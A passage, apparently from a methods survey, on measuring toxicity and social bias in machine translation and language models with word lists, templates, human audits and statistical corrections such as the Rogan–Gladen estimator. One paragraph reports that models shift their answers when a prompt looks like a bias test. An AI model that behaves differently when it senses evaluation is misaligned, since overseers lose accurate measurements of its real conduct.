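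Researchers also can't subtract 3.0% from the other rates as background noise, since the results would be negative. Most group names appear more often than "blicket" in a translation system's training data, so they probably cause fewer errors. A better control would use harmless words about as common in that data as the group names, such as names of unusual hobbies or jobs.

Both unfamiliar and ambiguous descriptors can cause errors. When Smith and colleagues gave HolisticBias sentences to BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot from Meta, few descriptors that were common in its training data produced confused replies. The exceptions included "pan", "ace" and "poly", which are common words with several meanings. All three belong to the sexual orientation axis, so ambiguity may explain part of that axis's high rate in translation too.

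The dataset already contains some useful controls. Costa-jussà and colleagues report that translations of terms ending in "-sexual", including "heterosexual", were very often flagged. If a list flags "heterosexual" about as often as "homosexual" in some language, the shared ending is a more likely cause than hostility toward gay people.

### One descriptor, hundreds of flags

"Queer" was among the most frequently mistranslated descriptors. Costa-jussà and colleagues give the number of toxic mistranslations it produced in four languages:

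| Language | Toxic mistranslations of "queer" | All flagged sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 218 | 898 | 24% |
| Catalan | 24 | 158 | 15% |
| Kinyarwanda | 374 | 5,264 | 7% |
| Basque | 201 | 4,802 | 4% |

Almost a quarter of the French flags, 218 sentences, came from the English word "queer." Correcting how the system translates it would lower the French rate from 0.19% to 0.14%. The effect is much larger on the sexual orientation axis, where those sentences would add about 1.7 percentage points to the French rate, more than the axis's average rate across all languages. "Queer" is also on the gender and sex axis, so the same mistake can raise the rates on both axes, and a reader might take the two increases for separate pieces of evidence.

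Costa-jussà and colleagues anticipated the objection that templates had merely copied a few errors, and replied that even "queer" did not produce 780 similar toxic translations in any of these languages. They also measured how much a descriptor's translation changed from noun to noun. Where it changed a lot and the system also seemed to rely little on the source sentence, 0.60% of translations were toxic, twice the average of 0.30%. Toxic output was therefore often unstable, and the sentences are not perfect copies of each other.

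The 780 sentences contain more information than one sentence would, but they are far from 780 independent tests. If the system mistranslates "queer" in 28% of its French sentences and makes almost no toxic errors with most other words, the descriptor is a good predictor of whether a sentence will be flagged.

Nouns and templates can multiply errors in the same way. The eight nouns with the highest detected rates all referred to parents or grandparents. Templates that express hatred, such as "I think [plural noun phrase] are the worst," had the highest rates, and templates that express love also had higher rates than neutral ones. A harmless word in a template may have a translation that is on the list, so these higher rates don't necessarily mean that the system adds insults when the speaker sounds angry.

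To find out which English word led to each flag, Costa-jussà and colleagues used software that estimates how much each source word contributed to each translated word. It traced the toxic word to the descriptor in 75.6% of flagged sentences, to the rest of the template in 17.4% and to the noun in 7.0%. These proportions varied greatly between languages. In Yoruba and Luo, most of the toxic words came from the template, and almost all of those came from "worst".

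One template out of 26 accounts for about 3.8% of the sentences. If a word list contained the usual translation of "worst", that template alone could produce a detected rate that high, even if none of the translations were insulting. Yoruba and Luo were two of the six languages with rates above 2%, so this possibility should be ruled out before concluding that the system translates especially badly into them. Such an error would matter less for comparisons between groups within Yoruba, because every group appears in the same template and the extra flags mostly cancel.

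A few languages can also dominate an average over all of them. Among 144 of the languages, the 19 with the most toxicity had an average rate of 1.33% for toxic words traced to descriptors, compared with 0.02% for the 57 with the least. By these figures, the 19 languages accounted for about 60% of such words. In some languages, one or two axes dominated the results. The overall ranking of axes therefore partly reflects a few languages and the word lists used for them, so researchers should check whether it holds in most languages before reporting it.

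### Telling a bad translation from a bad list

Sometimes the translation system is clearly at fault. It translated "queer" into Spanish and Catalan as *marica*, a related but much more offensive word, and "gangly" into Catalan as *malparit* ("bastard"). A user would want the developers to fix these errors whatever the word list contained.

In other cases the system may be right and the list wrong. "Black" was often flagged, which Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest may reflect racist associations with color in the translations. But the same flags would appear if a list contained a language's ordinary word for "black". We can't tell from the total number of flags whether to fix the system or the list.

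A gap in the English word list can also cause the problem. One of the descriptors, "trailer trash", is an insult for poor people, and it produced many flags. The English list flagged none of the source sentences, so even a faithful translation of this insult counts as added toxicity.

People can separate these cases by reading the flagged sentences, as human checkers did for eight of the languages. A quicker first step is to run the list over human translations of the same sentences. If it flags those too, the problem is probably in the list or the source. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) could supply some of these translations, but it has only three templates and 118 descriptors. Its developers chose 44 of those descriptors because they had led to the most toxicity in translation, so rates from it are not comparable with those from the full dataset.

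The cause of a real translation error matters for fixing it. A toxic word can be a mistranslation of something in the source or a *hallucination*, which corresponds to nothing in the source. Costa-jussà and colleagues treated a translated word as a likely hallucination if the source sentence contributed less than 40% to the system's choice of it. About 54% of toxic words fell below this threshold, but 45% of non-toxic words did too, which makes it a weak test for any single sentence.

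### Treating the descriptor as the unit

The simplest safeguard is to publish the detected rate for each descriptor before averaging the rates. The next simplest is to calculate confidence intervals using descriptors rather than sentences as the unit of analysis.

In an invented example, two groups each have ten descriptors, and each descriptor appears in 1,000 sentences. For group A, the word list flags 255 of the sentences for one descriptor and five for each of the other nine. For group B, it flags five sentences for each of five descriptors and 15 for each of the other five.

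| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged sentences | 300 of 10,000 | 100 of 10,000 |
| Detected rate | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Median rate of the descriptors | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Detected rate without the most flagged descriptor | 0.5% | 0.9% |

If we treat all 20,000 sentences as independent, the gap is 2.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 2.4. That looks conclusive. If we treat the descriptor as the unit instead, we first calculate a rate for each one and then measure how much these rates vary:

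standard error of the gap = √(variance of A's rates ÷ 10 + variance of B's rates ÷ 10).

The standard deviation of the rates is 7.9 percentage points for A and 0.5 for B, so the standard error of the gap is 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval now runs from about −3.7 to 7.7 points. The 20,000 sentences contain about as much information on the gap as 125 independent sentences would.

Even this interval is only approximate, because the usual formula works poorly for ten values with one extreme outlier. A *bootstrap* shows the problem more directly. It repeatedly draws ten descriptors at random from each group's ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gap. About 35% of the draws for group A leave out the problem descriptor, and in nearly all of those, group A appears less toxic than group B.

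Dropping one descriptor at a time shows which one the result depends on. Without the most flagged descriptor, A's rate falls from 3.0% to 0.5%, while dropping any other raises it to 3.3%. Deleting the outlier and reporting 0.5% as the true figure would hide a real fault if the flags are correct.

The wide interval is appropriate for the claim that the system is more toxic about group A, because that claim covers all the ways people refer to the group, and the ten descriptors are only a small sample of them. It isn't needed for the narrower claim that the system often turns this word into an insult, which the 255 flagged sentences support well if the flags are correct. An average that gives every descriptor equal weight can also be misleading, because people use some descriptors far more often than others. If the mistranslated word is the group's most common name, users will see many more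 insults than the 3.0% suggests.

Descriptors aren't always independent either. HolisticBias contains both "heavyset" and "heavy-set", and both "trans fem" and "trans femme". It is safer to treat such variants as one unit, and to drop related words, such as those ending in "-sexual", as a group. In comparisons between languages, the same checks should cover templates and nouns, since a word like "worst" can affect results in one language and not another.

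Adding ten nouns creates about 150,000 more sentences but little new information about a group. If the total number of sentences is fixed, testing each descriptor in 50 varied sentences instead of 780 would leave room for more descriptors and more templates with different wording.

### HONEST and the gender of insults

*HONEST* (Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, 2021) is a similar test for language models that complete sentences. It combines 28 words for people, half male and half female, with 15 sentence beginnings to make 420 incomplete sentences, such as "The woman dreams of being a", in each of six languages: English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian and Spanish. Native speakers checked the sentences because articles and adjectives change with the subject's gender in most of these languages.

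The researchers took each model's K most likely completions for every sentence and looked them up in HurtLex, the lexicon of hateful words that began as an Italian collection. The score is

HONEST score = completions containing a HurtLex word ÷ (number of sentences × K).

With 420 sentences and K = 20, the denominator is 8,400. Overall, about 4.3% of completions were hurtful.

The kinds of insult differed by gender. Words from HurtLex's categories for prostitution and female genitalia each made up about 9% of completions for women, compared with 1.4% and 3% for men. Words related to homosexuality made up 4% of completions for men and 1.2% for women. Nozza and colleagues acknowledge that completions such as "he is gay" aren't necessarily hurtful, but argue that sexual orientation shouldn't be a model's top completion for a neutral sentence.

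General derogatory words showed the opposite pattern from the sexual insults, with 12.3% for men and 9.2% for women. Nozza and colleagues attribute this difference to the lexicon. The Italian version contains *buffone*, *cretino* and *zotico* ("clown", "moron" and "lout") but not the feminine forms *buffona*, *cretina* and *zotica*, so it detects a smaller share of insults to women. They say their results therefore underestimate the problem. That is reasonable for the total number of insults, but the comparison between men and women in this category remains unreliable.

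Grammar might also exaggerate the gender difference in words for prostitution. If HurtLex lists mostly feminine nouns for prostitutes, they don't fit after a masculine article, so a model can rarely use them to complete a sentence about a man. But grammar is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because English articles have no gender and the BERT models, which fill in a missing word, still produced these words in 5.5% of English completions for women and 1.1% for men.

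A few words could still account for much of the gap. BERT's top 20 completions for a sentence are all different words, so with K = 20 a single word can make up at most 5% of completions. The English gap is 4.4 points, so "prostitute" alone could produce all of it by appearing in the top 20 for most sentences about women. That would still be a troubling stereotype, but a much narrower finding than a general tendency to insult women. A table of the most frequent matches for each gender would show whether the gap comes from a few words or many.

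The models' scores are also hard to compare because BERT filled the blank with one word, while GPT-2 continued the sentence with several, and the researchers counted GPT-2's completion as hurtful if any of those words was in HurtLex. In English, one BERT model scored 3.6% and GPT-2 scored 13.0%. If each word had an independent 3.6% chance of matching, a four-word completion would match about 13.6% of the time, so the difference in length could explain the whole gap.

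Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. When the researchers counted the top 20 completions (K = 20), the French GPT-2 had the highest score of any model, 17.8%, and FlauBERT, a French model similar to BERT, had the lowest, 2.4%. CamemBERT, another French model, scored 7.1% at K = 20 but 18.6% when they counted only the top completion. Whether French models appear more hurtful than others therefore depends on the choice of models and K.

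### HONEST in other languages

*Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (Touileb and Nozza, 2022) extended HONEST to Danish, Norwegian and Swedish and tested nine models with 750 templates. At K = 20, the scores ranged from 0.1% to 3.4%. The lowest scores are weak evidence that a model is harmless, because two of the models mostly filled the blanks with nonsense such as punctuation, which contains no insults.

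Touileb and Nozza also measured toxicity with Perspective API. Perspective didn't support Danish or Norwegian, so they translated those sentences into English, and they used English translations of the Swedish sentences too, to make the comparison fairer. Averaged over HurtLex's categories, the word-list rate was higher for women in five models and for men in four, but the Perspective rate was higher for women in all nine. For one large Norwegian model, an average of 2.5% of completions for women and 3.1% of those for men contained hurtful words from the list, while toxic sentences about women made up 3.1% of Perspective's results and those about men 0.6%.

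This disagreement shows that the choice of method can reverse the conclusion. We can't infer from it which method was right, because a classifier can also make more errors for one gender.

Touileb and Nozza briefly examined the Norwegian word list and found that it contained ambiguous and wrong words and lacked terms specific to Scandinavian culture. Words about homosexuality made up 0.37% of completions in the Scandinavian study, compared with 1.14% in the original study, and they attribute this difference to culture. But the Norwegian models produced no matches in this category, which would also happen if the list lacked the relevant Norwegian words.

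Later work found similar gaps. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025), which adapted HONEST to Arabic and German, reports that HurtLex's lists for these languages sometimes contained English insults but lacked local ones, which lowered the scores. A survey, *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), also warns that HONEST depends on the lexicon's coverage and cultural relevance.

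*FairBelief* (2024) ran HONEST on newer models, including Vicuna and BLOOM, and again found more hurtful completions for female subjects. The repeated result isn't an independent check of the method, because an error in HurtLex or the templates would affect the scores of every model tested with them.

### What happens when the templates are reworded

A result can hold for every descriptor and still depend on how the templates are phrased. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) tested this by rewording templates from earlier studies, for example changing "The situation makes [person] feel [emotional state]." to "[Person] is feeling [emotional state] due to the situation." A small group of language-technology experts then voted on which rewordings to keep.

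One of the tests checked whether a model that rates the emotional tone of sentences treats men and women differently. Of 40 rewordings, 13 changed the conclusion: nine removed a statistically significant difference, three introduced one, and one reversed the direction of the difference. In the other three tasks, including toxicity detection, rewording changed the measures of bias by anywhere from an 81% decrease to a 162% increase.

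The largest increase came from a test of whether a model associates character traits more with men or with women. With the template "[Target] is [attribute].", the model linked 21% of negative traits more strongly with men. Changing "is" to "was" raised the share to 71%, and changing "is" to "can be described as" lowered it to 3%. The conclusion of a study that used only one of these templates would therefore depend heavily on which one it used.

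These results come from RoBERTa, a model released in 2019, and none of the tests searched a system's output for listed words. Seshadri and colleagues also allowed rewordings that were not exact paraphrases, such as changes of tense, which may legitimately affect a prediction. Still, later studies have found the same kind of sensitivity in newer models.

In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested which pronouns six open models use for people with particular physical traits. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it included test-like instructions. For most of the models, the distribution of pronouns shifted by an average of about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias produced more "they" and less "he". Small changes to prompts from earlier studies often shifted or reversed the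 measured bias. If models also avoid insults when a prompt resembles a test, templates could understate how toxic the models are in ordinary use.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026) found a more moderate effect of wording in *BiAxisBias*. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five questions with the same meaning. For 17.1% of the combinations of model and stereotype, at least one rewording changed the answer. But some answers also changed when the wording stayed the same. When the researchers asked three times, answers changed 10.5% of the time with different wordings and 6.3% of the time with identical ones, so wording explained less than half of the instability.

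The ranking of the models was fairly stable too. Four of the wordings reversed at most 3.6% of the pairs in the overall ranking, although the fifth reversed 14.3%. Each model's score varied by 5 to 14 percentage points. Rewording therefore seems to be a bigger problem for reporting an exact rate than for finding out which of two very different models is worse.

Gan and colleagues also show that spreading questions over many templates reduces error without requiring more responses. They chose 200 responses per model in different ways and compared each result with the average over 360 templates. The average error was 10.6 points when the responses came from a single template and 1.9 when they were chosen at random from all the templates. Not all of the improvement comes from rephrasing, because the templates also varied in task and tone. For some of their confidence intervals, the researchers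 resampled whole stereotypes instead of individual answers, which follows the same principle as treating descriptors as the unit.

Templates can exaggerate a difference between groups even when the difference is real. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measured how clearly a model's internal activity distinguishes text about different demographic groups. With more natural paraphrases, the groups remained almost perfectly distinguishable, but the measured separation fell by roughly half or more. For gender in one model, it fell from 8.3 to 2.8. Toxicity rates are a different measure, so differences in them may not shrink by the same proportion.

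Generating paraphrases with a language model saves work, but *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that it may introduce that model's own biases. The paper describes an alternative that needs only nine pieces of text. Three versions each of a prompt's opening, instructions and ending, combined in two possible orders, give 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 variants. Many of these variants share most of their words, so they are no more independent than HolisticBias sentences, and the analysis should group them accordingly.

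Some models also refuse to answer certain prompts, however they are worded. In *Seeing Is Locating*, Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate places around the world on topics such as the intelligence of their residents. They left refused questions out of the ratings and multiplied each model's bias score by the square of the share of questions it answered, so a model that answered only half would have its score cut to a quarter. A refusal usually contains no listed word, so a toxicity test would count it as harmless. A group can then appear to attract less toxicity because the model answers fewer questions about it, so researchers should report refusals separately for each group and each template.

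## Checking the flags by hand and correcting the rates

Even with better lists and more varied templates, people have to read some of the flagged texts and some of the unflagged ones to find out how many flags are right. Researchers can then use those judgments to correct the detected rates, as long as the texts people read represent each group in the comparison.

### An audit that changed the ranking

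Costa-jussà and colleagues audited eight of the 164 languages in their 2022 study. For each language, a native-speaking linguist read every translation the word list had flagged and decided whether the listed word was toxic in that sentence. Native speakers also read the samples of unflagged translations described earlier, looking only for missing forms of listed words.

| Target language | Flagged | Harmless flags | Confirmed toxic | Unflagged sentences read | Missed forms found |
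|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 | 4,951 | 255 | 0 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 | 4,757 | 279 | 7 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 | 1,827 | 271 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 | 765 | 273 | 0 |
| French | 898 | 1 | 897 | 276 | 8 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 | 158 | 279 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 | 20 | 280 | 0 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 280 | 2 |

The study's "FP rate" of 35.8% for Western Persian is the share of flagged sentences that were harmless (one minus precision). The usual false positive rate, the share of harmless sentences that were flagged, was 0.09% (427 of about 472,000).

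Hand checking confirmed that the translation system had added toxicity to 897 sentences in French and 765 in Persian, although Persian had a third more flags. Of the Persian flags, 427 were harmless, compared with one of the French flags. A false positive rate of less than a tenth of a percent was enough to make Persian look worse than French.

No other pair of languages changed places, although Kinyarwanda's lead over Basque shrank from 462 flagged sentences to 194 confirmed ones. The study reports that fewer than 1% of flags were harmless in five of the languages, but one of the five, Traditional Chinese, had no flags to check.

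The reversal depends on the judgment of one Persian linguist. For Persian to match French, 132 of the 427 "harmless" verdicts (31%) would have to be wrong. That many separate mistakes would be surprising, but template sentences repeat the same words, so one doubtful verdict about a common word could affect 132 sentences. Publishing the harmless flags for each list entry would let readers check whether the result depends on a few such verdicts.

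### Why a few hundred unflagged sentences settle little

The audit is much less informative about toxic sentences that the lists missed. The eight misses in 276 French sentences are a rate of 2.9%. If that rate held for all 472,093 unflagged French translations, the lists would have missed about 13,700 toxic sentences, 15 times the number of confirmed flags.

The sample doesn't justify this calculation. It came from the sentences most likely to contain toxicity, so the miss rate in the rest was probably lower. But counting only variants of listed words left out every other kind of miss. The first problem probably makes the estimate of 13,700 too high and the second makes it too low, so it is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

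The study's introduction reports that false negatives were "below 3%" in every language. These figures are false omission rates (the share of unflagged sentences that are toxic), so they don't mean that the lists caught at least 97% of toxic sentences. Taken at face value, the 2.9% for French would mean that the list caught only about 6% of the toxic sentences (897 of roughly 14,600).

For Persian, the annotators found no misses in 273 sentences. The true rate could still be above zero, and the *rule of three* gives an approximate upper limit for it. If a share p of all unflagged sentences are misses, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so, as *Missing data as data* explains, the 95% confidence interval after a count of zero runs from 0 to about 3/n.

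With n = 273, the limit is 1.1%, which would be about 5,200 misses across all the unflagged Persian sentences, nearly seven times the 765 confirmed flags. To show that there were fewer than 132 Persian misses, too few to cancel French's lead, annotators would have to read about 10,700 randomly chosen Persian sentences without finding a miss.

The rule also assumes that the annotators would have recognized a miss. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked and how many patients they observed. In the translation audit, the search was both narrow and small. The annotators found no missed variants in 271 Spanish sentences, yet *Seamless* reports that the Spanish list caught only 33% of toxic utterances in labeled speech. Transcription errors probably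 lowered that figure.

Comparing groups requires a separate upper limit on the miss rate for each group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. If only 30 of the 273 Persian sentences mentioned sexual orientation and none of them were misses, the miss rate for that axis could still be up to 10%.

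### The same lists on ordinary sentences

Costa-jussà and colleagues also checked the flags in translations of the general sentences in FLORES-200. They found only 37 flags across the eight languages, and 32 were harmless. In Kinyarwanda, 94% of flags were right on the templates, but only four of 23 on FLORES-200. In Persian, 64% were right on the templates, but none of the nine on FLORES-200.

Nine flags are enough to show that the template figure doesn't apply here. If each Persian flag had an independent 64% chance of being right, all nine would be wrong only about 1 time in 10,000. The evidence would be weaker if one ambiguous word had caused several of the flags. But nine flags are too few to give a precise new figure. Even if they were independent, the true precision could be as high as 28%.

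The audit in *SeamlessM4T* found that 97–98% of flags on templates were right and 81–84% of flags on general sentences were wrong. It also shows that precision can differ between two systems checked with the same list. The developers compared SeamlessM4T with OpenAI's speech system Whisper on translations of general sentences into English. Whisper's output had about twice as many flags. Human checkers confirmed 80.3% of Whisper's flags and 42.3% of SeamlessM4T's.

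For every 100 SeamlessM4T flags, about 42 were right and 58 were wrong. Whisper had about 200 flags, of which about 161 were right and 39 were wrong. The two systems had fairly similar numbers of false alarms, but Whisper had 3.8 times as many confirmed toxic translations. Multiplying both flag counts by a shared precision would have left the ratio at 2 instead of 3.8. The correction needs a separate precision for each system, just as it does for each group.

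For the later paper *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, a native speaker checked SeamlessM4T's template translations and judged 30 of 856 Spanish flags to be wrong, whereas the 2022 linguist had found none wrong among 1,827. The two translation systems may have produced different words, or the two people may have used different standards for toxicity, but we can't tell which from the counts. The later check also left out the original system's unflagged translations, so we can't use it to estimate how many of that system's toxic translations were missed.

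### Correcting a detected rate from known error rates

Researchers who know a list's sensitivity and specificity can work backward from the detected rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving the formula for the detected rate gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*:

estimated true rate = (detected rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

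In the invented example of 1,000 texts, the list flagged 10.5%, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%. The estimated rate is (0.105 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.55 = 0.10, which is the true rate.

To compare groups, the error rates must come from each group separately. In both of the invented groups from earlier, A and B, 1% of texts are toxic and the list's sensitivity is 60%, but the false positive rate is 0.5% for A and 1.5% for B.

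| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected rate | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Corrected with each group's own error rates | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 0.2% | 1.8% |

Correcting each group's rate with its own error rates removes the false gap. If both groups are corrected with the average false positive rate of 1%, the gap widens, and B appears about 11 times as toxic as A instead of twice as toxic.

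Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. A language model graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One of the graded models was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but the grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, and the 95% confidence interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, was entirely on the wrong side of zero.

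Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points because the grader was too inaccurate. For one model, the grader's sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09, where 1 means that it performs no better than chance.

The same sum determines how well the correction works for a word list. The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so when this number is small, it magnifies every error in the numbers above it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. With D for the detected rate, T for the corrected rate, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, it is

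variance = [D(1 − D)/n + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of texts that the list searched, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and toxic texts that people labeled to measure the error rates. The divisor was about 0.42 for the English list in the translated-comments test and 0.04 for the average list. With the same numerator, the average list's corrected rate would have ten times the variance.

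*Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021), a study of antibody surveys, points out that enlarging the samples used to measure sensitivity or specificity can reduce the variance more than enlarging the main survey. This is very likely for word lists, which can easily search millions of texts. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless and 100 toxic texts for each group in the example above, and the list searches a very large corpus. The corrected rates are then 1.0% ± 0.7 points for A and 1.0% ± 1.3 points for B. More than 90% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

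Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels can give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 10 points for a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. That precision is useful for comparing chatbots that answer 40% and 60% of questions correctly, but it is too low to distinguish toxicity rates of 1% and 2%.

### When the correction breaks down

Error rates measured on one kind of text can give impossible results on another. In the translated-comments test, the French list had a sensitivity of 63.6% and a false positive rate of 6.7%. It flagged only 0.19% of the French template sentences, so the corrected rate would be (0.0019 − 0.067) ÷ 0.569, or about −11%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024), a paper on medical testing, notes that the corrected rate is negative whenever the detected rate is below the false positive rate. Researchers sometimes replace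 a negative rate with zero, but doing so here would hide that the error rates came from the wrong kind of text.

A detected rate of zero is also hard to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check that missed about four in five kinds of failure by AI agents handling transactions. In one case the check reported no failures, and the paper concludes that one can infer almost nothing about the true rate from such a result. Similarly, the Traditional Chinese translations could contain toxicity even though none were flagged.

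When the check did report failures, the paper could only illustrate how large the undercount might be. With the sensitivity it measured, a reported rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29–56%. But that sensitivity was the share of failure types detected, and the formula needs the share of individual failures detected. Word lists raise the same problem. A list that contains half of the known slurs against a group may catch far more or far less than half of the abusive texts, depending on how common each slur is.

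Repeated sentences can also make a corrected rate look too certain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. Many of the 65,704 pairs came from the same paper, so they were not independent. To calculate confidence intervals, the researchers drew 82 whole papers at random, with replacement, and repeated this 10,000 times. Each time, they recalculated the rate with newly drawn values for sensitivity and specificity, to reflect the uncertainty in both. A study that uses templates can resample whole descriptors in the same way, keeping all the sentences for each descriptor together.

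Before correcting a comparison, researchers should publish each group's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference between the groups in sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, the groups should not share error rates. But an interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing them is safe. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction changed a true difference of +0.3 points to −8.9 points.

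### Labeling a sample of the corpus itself

Often it is better to label texts from the corpus under study than to borrow error rates from elsewhere. In *stratified sampling*, researchers randomly select some flagged and some unflagged texts about each group, and people label them. The estimate is

true rate = share flagged × precision + share unflagged × false omission rate.

The corrected rate is 1.1% × 55% + 98.9% × 0.4% = 1.0% for group A and 2.1% × 29% + 97.9% × 0.4% = 1.0% for group B. The correction works whatever the list's error rates are, even if they differ between groups, because the human labels measure the mistakes directly. Statisticians call such estimates *design-based* because they rely on the random selection of texts and not on a model of the errors.

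A *prediction-powered* estimate starts from a random sample of the whole corpus. Researchers calculate the share of the sample that people judged toxic and then adjust it according to how often the list flags the sample and the full corpus:

true rate = toxic share of the sample + λ × (detected rate in the corpus − detected rate in the sample).

Suppose 1,000 random texts about group A include 12 toxic texts and 14 flagged ones, while the list flags 1.1% of the full corpus. The sample contains too many flagged texts, so it probably contains too many toxic texts as well. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.2% + (1.1% − 1.4%) = 0.9%. Fiedler describes a version that chooses λ to minimize the variance. Here, λ would be about 0.54, giving an estimate of 1.04%. For a list that performs no better than chance, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely on the human labels alone. This is an advantage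 over the Rogan–Gladen formula, which becomes unstable with such a list.

The table gives each method's 95% margin of error for the difference between the rates of groups A and B, again assuming a very large corpus.

| Method | Margin with 1,100 labels per group | Labels per group for a margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, with separate error rates for each group | 1.5 points | 9,700 |
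| Random sample, without using the list | 0.8 points | 3,000 |
| Random sample with a prediction-powered estimate | 0.7 points | 2,300 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged texts | 0.6 points | 1,500 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the list. The table also makes the method look better than it would be in practice, because the figures are based on one in eleven of the labeled texts being toxic, and finding that many toxic texts takes far more reading when they make up 1% of the corpus. The method is mainly useful when someone has already measured the list's error rates on very similar texts.

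Detecting smaller differences takes many more labels. A margin of 0.25 points would take about 6,100 labels per group, even if researchers sample flagged and unflagged texts separately. If about 10% of texts are toxic and the list performs as in the example of 1,000 texts, about 1,100 labels per group give a margin of two points. These figures are planning estimates. When toxicity is rare, a sample of 1,000 unflagged texts may contain only four toxic ones, and finding two or seven instead would change the result noticeably.

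Most of the labels should go to unflagged texts. *Neyman allocation*, one of the sampling strategies that Wu and Resnick discuss, divides the labels according to the size of each part of the corpus and how much the labels within it vary. It assigns about 12 unflagged texts for every flagged one in group A, and about seven in group B. The 2022 audit did the opposite in Kinyarwanda, where a linguist read 5,264 flagged sentences and annotators read only 255 unflagged ones.

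A classifier can make the reading more efficient by sorting the unflagged texts into those likely and unlikely to be toxic. Annotators can then read a larger share of the likely ones, provided that the calculation weights each set by the total number of texts in it. The 2022 sample of high-risk sentences could have fit this design if it had also included a random sample of the remaining sentences.

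Ignoring the weights gives misleading error rates. If annotators read 100 flagged and 1,000 unflagged texts about group A, they will find about 55 toxic texts in the first set and four in the second. Dividing 55 by 59 gives a sensitivity of 93%, but the true figure is 60%, because each unflagged text in the sample represents many more texts than each flagged one does.

The choice of method also depends on where the labels come from. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge whose sensitivity and specificity stayed the same while the true rate differed between the labeled data and the data under study. The Rogan–Gladen estimate remained accurate, but a prediction-powered estimate and one based on precision did not. This is a reason not to correct this year's rates with last year's labels, but it doesn't count against stratified or prediction-powered estimates when the labels are a random sample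 of the corpus under study.

Labels from one group may not give the right correction for another either. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) used a classifier to find political comments on Reddit. Among comments with the same score, those from political forums were much more likely to be political. The researchers therefore labeled separate samples from political and other forums, which lowered their estimate of political discussion in the other forums.

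### When the annotators disagree

All of these corrections treat the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. This assumption is often unrealistic for toxicity, especially for reclaimed slurs.

Even occasional human errors matter when toxicity is rare. Suppose the annotators recognize every toxic text about group A but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones as toxic. In 1,000 unflagged texts, they would report about 14 toxic texts instead of four, and the corrected rate would be about 2.0% instead of 1.0%. If they made this mistake only for group A, they would create a false gap of one percentage point, as large as the one the list created. Labeling more texts would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

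A second annotator can reread every text that the first one labeled toxic. This adds little work, because few of the unflagged texts get that label, and it corrects many occasional mistakes. It won't catch toxic texts that the first annotator missed, so the second annotator should also reread a random sample of the texts labeled harmless. When the groups share a language, the same people should label texts about all of them, in random order, so that a strict annotator affects the results for every group.

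Comparisons between languages are harder, because different people usually label each language. In the 2022 audit, one linguist per language checked the flagged sentences, so the comparison between Persian and French is partly a comparison of two linguists' judgments. Several annotators per language would show how much the rates vary from person to person. The checkers in the audits of these translation systems were also the researchers or their colleagues, and outside annotators might have labeled some sentences differently.

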